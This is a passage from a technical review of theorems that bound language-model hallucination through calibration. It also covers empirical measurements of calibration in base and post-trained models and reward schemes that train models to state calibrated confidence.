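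Logistic regression can't adjust its own output in this way, but a deep network can with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that well-trained networks are often calibrated because their developers, or the training algorithm, would already have made such an easy improvement. They present this as a heuristic rather than a theorem.

Adding layers to a network makes it larger, so it may fall outside the class that the developer is searching. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this problem for squared error. If scores have a calibration error of β on some group of cases, weighted by how common the group is, a simple correction lowers the loss by at least β² and makes the network only somewhat larger. Because the loss can't fall below zero, large reductions can't remain possible at every size. The theorem covers networks whose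 loss is close to the lowest possible for their size, but training isn't guaranteed to find such a network.

A language model faces a further difficulty because it writes one token at a time, while the rescaling applies to whole responses. Let $h$ be the probability, given the text so far, that the finished response will be above the threshold. To rescale its responses by $s$, the model has to multiply the probability of each next token by

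$$\frac{1 + (s-1)\,h_{\text{after the token}}}{1 + (s-1)\,h_{\text{before the token}}}$$

The model can learn to do this only if it can estimate $h$ early. For a birthday, the first token must already depend on whether the model has seen the date. Nakkiran and colleagues derive a similar formula for corrections to a model's confidence in its answer. They expect calibration to fail when a model can't predict its own answer before it starts to write, as with hard problems that take many steps of reasoning.

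They also point out that the loss has to be locally optimal on the kind of question under test, not just on pretraining text as a whole. δ must also be measured on that kind of question, because the bound for birthdays depends only on the gap for birthdays. A model might put too much probability above the threshold for birthdays and too little for other questions, so that the overall slope is zero even though the gap for birthdays is not.

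Finally, the argument concerns the loss on the text distribution, whereas training lowers the loss on a sample of it. The model that repeats seen birthdays and otherwise says IDK has a finite loss on its training text but an infinite loss on fresh text, because it gives zero probability to dates that appear there. Błasiok and colleagues use this distinction to explain why earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated. Developers trained those networks until they fitted small datasets perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images. Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, in which case the two losses stay close.

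An experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to propose chemical formulas, using training sets with different monofact rates. The ECE on new questions was nearly the same at every monofact rate after one pass through the training set, but it increased with the monofact rate after three or five passes. The experiment measured the ECE rather than δ, and it adjusted a finished model with a few thousand examples, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining.

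### Facts seen once, with prompts

To get a numerical bound for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues return to their model in which the text either answers a prompt correctly or says IDK. Each prompt's right answer is picked at random from a list of possible answers, independently of all other prompts. The singleton rate is the number of prompts that the training text answers exactly once, ignoring IDK replies, divided by the number of training examples $N$. If four documents say that somebody's birthday is unknown and a fifth gives the date, the prompt asking for that birthday counts as a singleton.

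Let $K$ again be the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For any training program, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

There is also a program whose error rate is, with the same probability, at most slightly above the singleton rate. It repeats the answers it has seen. For other prompts, it outputs IDK as often as it appears in the text and otherwise picks evenly among the possible answers. Kalai and colleagues show that the program's δ is zero at every threshold, so it has perfect generative calibration. The table gives both limits for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.2.

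| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound, any program | Upper bound, calibrated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |

With 100 million examples, the calibrated program's error rate lies between 18.0% and 20.1%. With one million, the lower bound is much weaker, mainly because the published formula uses loose rounding. The separate terms in the proof subtract only 0.039 for sampling, giving a bound of 0.155 − δ.

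The proof starts from the theorem above and needs only a lower bound on the misclassification rate. Consider a prompt that the training text never answered. As in the 2024 proof, one can draw the right answer after the program has finished. Suppose the generator's rule labels 100 of the 365 dates valid. The rule wrongly rejects the right date if it is among the other 265, which has probability 265/365. It wrongly accepts a random wrong date with probability 100/365. Each kind of date makes up half the test, so the expected misclassification rate is ½ × (265/365 + 100/365) = ½, however many dates the rule accepts. Doubling this rate and weighting it by how often the text answers such prompts gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

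This theorem works much better for birthdays than the 2024 one. At the same 1% risk of failure, the term that lowered Kalai and Vempala's bound by 0.82 shrinks to 2/364, or about 0.005. It also applies when some questions are far more popular than others, because it doesn't require all unseen claims to have the same expected frequency. Instead, it assumes that every possible answer to an unanswered prompt is equally likely, which excludes educated guesses.

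Kalai and colleagues summarize the result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread because the singleton rate is calculated by dividing by the number of training examples, not the number of different facts. Suppose the training data gives 100 people's birthdays, 20 of them once and 80 of them ten times each. A fifth of the birthdays appear once, but the singleton rate is 20/820, or 2.4%.

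### The model that always says "I don't know"

A model that answers every prompt with IDK makes no errors, so the lower bound on its error rate can't be above zero. In the birthday example, IDK is the only response above the threshold. It makes up all of the model's output and 20% of the text, so δ is 0.8. In general, this model's δ is the share of replies in the text that answer the question. The rule labels every correct date an error. Correct dates are 80% of the text and 40% of the test, so twice the misclassification rate is also 0.8. The bound is 0.8 − 0.005 − 0.8, which is slightly below zero.

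The table compares this model with some others in the same example.

| Model | Birthdays it has seen | Other birthdays | 2 × misclassification | δ | Lower bound | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Like the text | IDK 20%, otherwise a random date | 0.20 | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Silent | IDK | IDK | 0.80 | 0.80 | none | 0% |
| Cautious | Like the text | IDK | 0.20 | 0.20 | none | 0% |
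| Bluffing | Right date | One arbitrary date per person, always the same | 0.40 | 0.40 | none | 24.9% |

The cautious model is the most useful of the four, and its δ of 0.2 is almost the smallest that an error-free model with this knowledge could have. But a large δ doesn't show that a model is cautious, since the bluffing model has an even larger one and makes the most errors. Like the cautious model, it puts more probability above the threshold than the text does, but the excess is on wrong dates rather than on IDK.

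Cross-entropy loss pushes a model away from almost always answering IDK. Suppose the silent model answers IDK 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all the dates, which keeps its loss finite. Its error rate is about 1%. The best rescaling at the threshold cuts IDK to 20%, its share of the text. This lowers the loss by 3.2 per reply, but the rescaled model gives a random date 80% of the time, and that date is nearly always wrong.

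Adding more IDK replies to the training text would not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis allows for many abstentions in the text. Writers say IDK when they don't know something, but the gaps in their knowledge may differ from the model's. A calibrated model says IDK as often as they do. To avoid errors, it would have to say IDK whenever it lacks the answer, even when most writers would have known it.

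For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies IDK to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its δ is large if the training text often contains answers to the questions it declines. They conclude that models trained to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated, but this applies only to generative calibration. The system could still have perfect confidence calibration if it attached a score of 1 to every date it gives.

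### Questions with exactly one valid response

The main theorem is useless for questions with very few possible responses. A true-or-false question has one valid response and one wrong one, so $k/K$ is 1 and the bound can't be positive. For such questions, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem with no calibration term. Suppose every prompt has exactly one valid response, IDK is not valid, and each prompt has at least $C$ choices. Then

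$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) \times \text{opt}$$

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model in a given class can achieve on Is-It-Valid, using any threshold. If opt is 20%, every model in the class must answer at least 30% of four-choice questions incorrectly.

The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1. A response with probability 0.3 is then above the threshold 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The rule therefore rejects the valid response with a probability equal to the model's error rate on that prompt. It accepts a random wrong response with a probability of at most the error rate divided by $C - 1$, because at least $C - 1$ wrong responses share the error. Each case makes up half the test, so the average misclassification rate is at most

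$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\right)$$

At least one threshold has a rate no higher than this average, and opt is no larger than that rate. Rearranging gives the theorem.

This theorem implies the earlier result that a trigram model choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" must be wrong at least half the time. No threshold can separate right endings from wrong ones, so opt is one half, and with two choices the error rate is also at least one half.

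The theorem needs no calibration term because any probability a model does not assign to the valid response must go to wrong ones. If IDK also counts as valid, that probability can go to IDK instead, so a model can avoid errors without identifying the right answer.

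## How calibrated real language models are

The lower bounds on hallucination subtract a calibration error, so they constrain a real model only if that error is small. Most published measurements of calibration compare a model's scores with the correctness of its answers. Far fewer compare how often a model makes a claim with how often the claim occurs in text, which is the comparison the bounds use.

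### From an answer to a calibration error

A short answer to a trivia question usually makes one claim, which a program can compare with a list of accepted answers. A long answer can make many, so researchers typically have a second language model separate the text into self-contained claims. They then check each claim against reference documents, give it a confidence score, and bin the claims by score to calculate the ECE.

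How an answer is split into claims affects the measured truth rate. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the year. If the second model keeps them together, a wrong year makes the whole sentence count as false, and the measured rate drops although the output is the same. Claims from one answer also tend to be wrong together. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong, so 1,000 claims from 50 biographies carry much less information than 1,000 claims from separate questions.

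The score determines which definition of calibration a test examines.

| Score | How researchers obtain it | Calibration tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The model writes a number next to its answer | Confidence |
| Probability of "Yes" | The model reads its own answer and a question asking whether it is correct | Confidence |
| Average token probability | They take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens | Confidence |
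| Support from evidence | Another model estimates whether a document supports the claim | Confidence, but the checker's rather than the generator's |
| Agreement between samples | They group repeated answers by meaning and take the largest group's share | Confidence, and also generative for the top answer if text always gives one right answer |
| Share above a threshold | They compare the model's output with real text | Generative |

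To measure agreement, Nakkiran and colleagues collect 50 responses to each question. For factual questions, a second model decides which answers mean the same thing, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". Measuring the probability of "Yes" takes much less computation because it needs only one extra token. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divide that probability by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so that probability on irrelevant tokens doesn't lower the score.

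### Errors that come from the measurement

Even perfectly calibrated scores produce a positive ECE in a finite sample, because the ECE adds up the absolute values of chance deviations, so they can't cancel out. With ten bins of equal size and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected ECE is about 0.07 for 200 independent claims, 0.04 for 600 and 0.007 for 22,000. An ECE of 0.05 could therefore be due to chance in a small test, but in a large one it reflects real miscalibration.

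If a model's confidence is measured as the share of samples that give its most common answer, taking too few samples per question makes the model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability and one of them is right. Its most common answer is then right half the time. In five samples, however, that answer makes up at least 60%, and 69% on average, so the measured confidence is on average 19 percentage points too high. With 50 samples, the average share is 56%.

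Grading errors distort the curve even if they are random. If a grader mislabels a fraction $e$ of the claims at every score, calibrated claims with score $z$ appear true at the rate

$$z(1-e) + (1-z)e = z + e(1-2z)$$

With $e = 0.1$, claims scored 0.9 appear to be true 82% of the time, and claims scored 0.1 appear to be true 18% of the time. Calibrated scores therefore look overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom.

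The length correction in average token probability gives wordy answers higher scores, and chat models tend to be wordy. If a model answers with a single token that has a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.4. If it puts the same token in a sentence with nine others that are nearly certain, the score is the geometric mean, $0.4^{1/10}$, or about 0.91.

### Calibration and ranking

Real scores can also have a low ECE without separating true claims from false ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six ways of detecting hallucinations in 600 responses from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

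| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation (the model rates its claims from 1 to 10) | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| Entailment (a classifier tests whether the context supports the claims) | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how widely five samples spread over different meanings) | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Judge model | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Retrieved evidence | 0.510 | 0.454 |

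Semantic entropy has by far the lowest ECE but ranks responses barely better than chance. In practice it is little better than giving every response the same score, equal to the overall hallucination rate of about 56%.

Its ECE also depends on a correction that Cherif made after seeing the results. Semantic entropy, the judge and retrieved evidence tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct responses, so Cherif replaced each of their scores $s$ with $1-s$. This changes calibration, because a score of 0.2 becomes 0.8, although the paper states that it has no effect. For retrieved evidence, the reversal also worsened the ranking over all 600 responses, since the AUROC was 0.454 afterwards and must therefore have been 0.546 before.

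The scores from agreement between samples show the opposite combination. In the eighth of responses with the lowest scores, the average score was 0.57, but 27% were correct. In the highest eighth, the average was 0.93, but 64% were correct. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would almost close both gaps, but the AUROC would stay at 0.638 because the order of the responses wouldn't change. An engineer with some checked answers can often repair poor calibration this way, but such an adjustment doesn't make the scores better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones.

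### Base models

The best-known evidence on base models is a pair of GPT-4 graphs that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. After reinforcement learning, they no longer did. The graphs are now mainly of historical interest because they cover only one old model and questions answered with a single letter.

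Nakkiran and colleagues provide much broader evidence on free-text answers. They ran more than 650 tests of agreement between samples, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Their question sets include two of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, one of which is SimpleQA, chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt started with five solved examples to show the model whether to answer in a phrase, in a sentence or after step-by-step reasoning.

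Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in phrases or full sentences. Calibration did not depend on accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models are better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues saw no such trend when they measured calibration on the meanings of answers.

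Other scores give similar but less uniform results. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE between 0.017 and 0.097 for the average token probabilities of five base models on 22,267 factual questions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports ECEs from 0.023 to 0.150 for its base models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested whether calibration depends on a question's wording. Rewording the questions did little to improve the calibration of the Llama 2 base model, which suggests it was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat version was more sensitive to wording.

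Base models are poorly calibrated when they write their confidence as a percentage. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B for answers and confidence percentages, and found an ECE of 0.53 on one set of questions and an average of 0.40 on six others. This doesn't contradict the other results, because pretraining trains a model to write percentages where people would write them, which does little to make those percentages match how often the model's own answers are right.

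### What post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the cross-entropy loss, but on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers and makes those with high rewards more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

Rewarding a model for right answers can destroy its calibration. Suppose that, for some kind of question, the right answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model can't tell which questions are which. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The model is then calibrated, and it is right 52% of the time. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is highest if it always answers A. This raises its accuracy to 60%, but its probability for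 A is now 100%, so the ECE is 0.40.

DPO has a similar effect because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whatever the model knows about either of them. When Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO for ten passes through the same data, its ECE rose from 0.282 after one pass to 0.410 after ten, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

They also compared five base models with their post-trained versions.

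| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Falling accuracy explains only part of the increase. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points but the ECE rose by 25, so the average score must have risen. Wrong answers with a score of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common. The base models produced between 38 and 104 of them, and the post-trained models produced between 560 and 2,061.

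Some of this comes from the chat format rather than from what the model learned. Huang and colleagues tested three post-trained models both in their usual chat format and with the plain prompts used for the base models. Mistral-7B made 63 high-scoring errors before post-training, 864 after it with plain prompts and 1,630 in the chat format. By their counts, changes in the model itself account for 51% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B, and the chat format accounts for the rest, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the model. Longer answers in the chat format may have contributed by raising the average token probability.

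Experiments that start from the same model suggest that training on rewards and preferences is the main cause of miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three models from one Mistral lineage. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was clearly not. Xie and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning cut the ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while reinforcement learning and DPO made the scores less reliable. However, the supervised examples included questions about whether an answer was correct, so this training taught the model the score directly.

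*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* found that supervised fine-tuning can seriously harm calibration on questions unlike the training examples. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the example's next token to other tokens, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The harm is consistent with the argument from cross-entropy loss, which implies calibration only on text like the training text. Even so, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration than reinforcement learning, including on unfamiliar data.

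The same paper explains why more of the usual reinforcement learning doesn't repair the damage. It sampled 64 responses to each question and examined the probability of the final decision in each. The samples did not cover a range of confidence levels, so training had no cautious responses to reinforce.

Some confidence scores still separate a post-trained model's good answers from its bad ones, but others do not. Huang and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 after post-training. When they sampled ten more responses to the questions with high-scoring errors, 68% of those errors recurred unchanged, so disagreement between samples no longer indicated an error. But Xie and colleagues, who mostly used the probability of "Yes" or of a label as the score, found average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 for five post-trained models. Those scores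 were still useful for detecting errors, even though the models' average ECEs ranged from 0.11 to 0.26.

Post-training also affects generative calibration. Hu and colleagues cite research in which each stage of post-training, from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, made a model's output less diverse. The research also found that leading models produced fewer distinct responses than human writers. If the human responses are a fair sample of text, this narrowing is a sign of generative miscalibration, because a calibrated generator never sharpens the text distribution.

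### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning before answering can break calibration even in a base model. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority of samples agreed on it. Suppose 35 of 50 samples give the right answer to every problem. The model's confidence is then 70%, but its most common answer is right 100% of the time. A user who takes a single sample still gets a wrong answer 30% of the time, so this miscalibration adds errors rather than preventing them. A majority vote over many samples would remove these errors.

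Nakkiran and colleagues had expected this failure. To test whether it arises because a model can't predict its own answer, they trained small add-ons to predict each base model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The add-ons never saw which answers were right. Across five model sizes and three response styles, calibration was good where the add-ons predicted accurately and poor where they didn't, which happened mainly with step-by-step reasoning.

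*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tested how well models judge a problem's difficulty before reasoning about it. The average AUROC over four sets of competition and other mathematics problems was 0.594 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It fell to 0.526 after fine-tuning on long reasoning texts written by a stronger model. Some of these sets contain only a few dozen problems, so the difference between the two models is less certain than the finding that both are close to chance.

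### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning harms calibration because the usual reward ignores confidence, so researchers have tried including it in the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model write an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

The squared term is known as the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

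$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when it states $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared term alone, the best policy would be to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state zero confidence, which incurs no penalty. Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic one brings the problem back, even though the logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then receive $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that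 the method works for any score that rewards honest probabilities and has a suitable limit on its penalties. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, so the proof does not cover it.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One of the two relevant paragraphs was removed from a third of the questions, and both were removed from another third, so that the model would often lack information it needed. It was then tested on similar questions and on six other sets of questions.

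| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for the scores | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

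When the model was trained for correctness alone, its ECE equaled its error rate on both kinds of questions and its AUROC was 0.50, as expected from a model that states 100% confidence almost every time. The new reward almost eliminated the ECE on familiar questions with little change in accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A separate classifier did nearly as well on familiar questions, but it required training and running a second model.

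Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with this reward to skip the analysis, its ECE on familiar questions rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training of this kind makes confidence scores better calibrated but doesn't necessarily make false claims rarer. For a random guess at a stranger's birthday, the expected reward $p^2$ is tiny but positive, so the training doesn't discourage guessing, and the model learns to write a confidence of 0.3% next to the date.

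Later methods change what the model has to estimate. *CALIBER* (2026) trains it to state confidence both before and after reasoning. The target before reasoning is the model's success rate across its attempts at the question, which is less noisy than the outcome of one attempt. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong label with a target based on entropy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards the model when agreement between its samples tracks correctness, without using a stated number. This reward acts directly on how often the model produces each answer, so it can change generative calibration as well as confidence calibration.

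Training that lowers ECE can make ranking worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked models as they were trained on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' method and two related ones. ECE and squared error improved, but AUROC got worse. The models tried only a few different confidence values for each question, so there were few alternatives for the reward to reinforce. An initial round of supervised training on confidence doubled the number of different values, and all three measures then improved without a loss of accuracy.

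### Leading models in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, provides comparable figures for models from many developers. Scale AI, which publishes the results, asks each model for its confidence and reports the root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gaps before averaging them, so with the same bins it is never smaller than the ECE. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the results as of 18 February 2026, which predate the newest models. The last column of the table gives the error each model would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

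| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

All of these models were badly overconfident. The more accurate ones had lower calibration errors, partly because a model that is right more often has less room for overconfidence. Gemini had the highest accuracy, yet its calibration error was only 4 percentage points below that of a model that is always certain. Claude and GPT-5 Pro were each about 20 points below.

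The exam probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the reference answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong. These errors are unlikely to explain gaps of nearly 50 points, since those subjects are only part of the exam. The difficulty of the questions also matters, because a model whose confidence matches its accuracy on average over everyday questions can be far too confident on unusually hard ones. According to Hu and colleagues, stated confidence also exceeded accuracy for every model in the original SimpleQA study.

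### Whether base models meet the theorems' premise

The theorems assume generative calibration. The tests of agreement between samples come closest to measuring it, because each question has one reference answer. Base models that answer directly do well on these tests, which supports both the assumption and the argument that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration.

These tests provide little information about improbable answers, though, and the bounds depend on those answers. For birthdays, the threshold gap δ compares the model with text at a probability of 1/364, which is too small to estimate from 50 samples. If a model picks a random date for a stranger, its most common date will usually appear twice in 50 samples and score 4%, although the true probability is below 0.3%.

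In the bigram models of Miao and Kearns, miscalibration among the least probable statements shrank towards zero as the monofact rate fell. When many facts were seen only once, the models were less well calibrated on these statements, which are the ones that matter for the bound.

Assuming a small δ is easier to defend than assuming a small Mis, because it requires training to find only one correction. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect language models to be calibrated over their entire distribution of answers, since training would have to find too many separate corrections. But the argument that training finds the one correction needed for a small δ applies to models that minimise cross-entropy. Most chatbots are trained further with reinforcement learning or preference training, so the calibration of their base models is no evidence that the chatbots have a small δ.

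## What happens when calibration is given up

Post-training leaves many models miscalibrated, so lower bounds on hallucination that subtract a calibration error may not constrain them at all. Das and Srivastava used Kalai and Vempala's framework to examine whether miscalibration protects a model from hallucinating. They found that the answer depends on a simpler quantity than calibration, which is how often the model makes claims that are absent from its training text.

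### Innovation

Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as the probability $g(U)$ that it gives to unseen claims. A model innovates if this rate is above zero. When the training text contains no errors, every false claim is unseen, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates.

The converse needs two premises of the 2024 theorem: facts are rare, and the training text makes every unseen claim equally likely to be true. Let $K$ now be the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ the number of unseen claims. The proof is short:

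1. Since the model innovates, it produces some unseen claim $y$ with positive probability.
2. Let $q$ be the probability that an unseen claim is true. The expected number of unseen facts is $q|U|$, which can't exceed $K$, so $q \le K/|U|$.
3. The claim $y$ is therefore false with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$, and if it is false, the model hallucinates.

$$\Pr[\,g(H) > 0 \mid \text{training text}\,] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{K}{|U|}$$

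With a million facts and $10^{12}$ unseen claims, any model that innovates at all has at least a 99.9999% probability of hallucinating. The proof does not use calibration, and a badly calibrated generator can innovate just as much as a calibrated one. Calibration matters only because a calibrated generator gives some probability to every claim that people state, and so innovates whenever the training text has missed a fact.

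On its own, this theorem is weak, because a neural language model gives every string some probability and therefore always innovates a little. The useful question is how much of the innovation is false. The hallucination rate equals the innovation rate minus the lucky guesses, and lucky guesses make up an expected share of at most $K/|U|$ of the innovation. Markov's inequality turns this average into a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

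$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

In the same example, with a 1% risk of failure, at least 99.99% of the innovation is false. A model with an innovation rate of 20% hallucinates at least 19.998% of the time.

This bound drops to zero if the acceptable risk is as low as $K/|U|$, or one in a million here. Das and Srivastava prove another bound for that case. If the model gives no unseen claim a probability above $g(U)/(K+1)$, the unseen facts, of which there are at most $K$, get at most $K g(U)/(K+1)$ in total, so at least $g(U)/(K+1)$ goes to falsehoods. If some unseen claim gets more than $g(U)/(K+1)$, that claim is almost certainly false. Either way, $g(H) \ge g(U)/(K+1)$ with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$. This bound is nearly certain to hold, but it is tiny. For an innovation rate of 20%, it guarantees a hallucination rate of at least two in ten million.

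Compared with the 2024 theorem, these bounds need neither regular probabilities nor a calibration error, and they don't weaken as the training text grows. The price appears when Das and Srivastava translate innovation back into missing mass:

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \frac{p(U)}{K+1} - \frac{1}{\eta\,|U|} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$$

The division by $K+1$ allows for the worst case, in which averaging within a group moves nearly all of an unseen fact's probability to $K$ seen ones. With a missing mass of 0.2 and a million facts, the first term is 0.0000002, so even a miscalibration of one in a million makes the bound negative. The new results are therefore almost uninformative when stated in terms of missing mass, though they are strong in terms of innovation. The original theorem gave 0.1935 − Mis in a similar example, but it needed the extra premise.

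Miscalibration therefore reduces hallucination only if it moves probability from unseen claims back to seen facts, or to abstention. Among the earlier generators, which ranged from repeating to inventing, the one with an innovation rate of 0% and the one with a rate of 40% were equally miscalibrated, but only the one with the 40% rate hallucinated.

Das and Srivastava's theorem assumes that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. But they note that if people or programs check a model's claims and its developer retrains it on the results, the model may hallucinate less while innovating as much as before. Retrieval changes less in their framework, because they treat the documents that a system can look up as an addition to its training text, and the system can still make claims found in neither.

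### Innovation in generated reviews

A developer can estimate the innovation rate by sampling a model's output and searching the training text for it, which is much easier than measuring Mis. Das and Srivastava tested whether this rate tracks hallucination when their premises fail. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews of at most 20 words. They labelled about 900 of the generated texts by hand and had four language models judge the texts as well. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate.

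The judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the test measured how often the models wrote something that didn't pass for a review. Models that look back only one word write mostly new gibberish, while models that look back six words mostly copy, so the innovation and hallucination rates necessarily rise and fall together. A competent language model could write a thousand new reviews that all pass, giving it an innovation rate of 100% and no hallucinations by this test.

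The same problem limits innovation as a warning sign for chatbots. A model that has learned arithmetic innovates whenever it states a sum that isn't in its training text, even though the sum may well be right. Exact matching also counts a reworded fact as new. Das and Srivastava tried a looser version that counts a text as new only if a second model finds nothing very similar in the training data, and they got much the same results.

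### Miscalibrating a model on purpose

Miao and Kearns deliberately increased miscalibration and measured the effect on hallucination. To control the monofact rate, they copied each fact a random number of times and sampled their training data from the copies. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts very many copies and most facts only a few. Changing the distribution's shape let them vary the monofact rate across almost its whole range.

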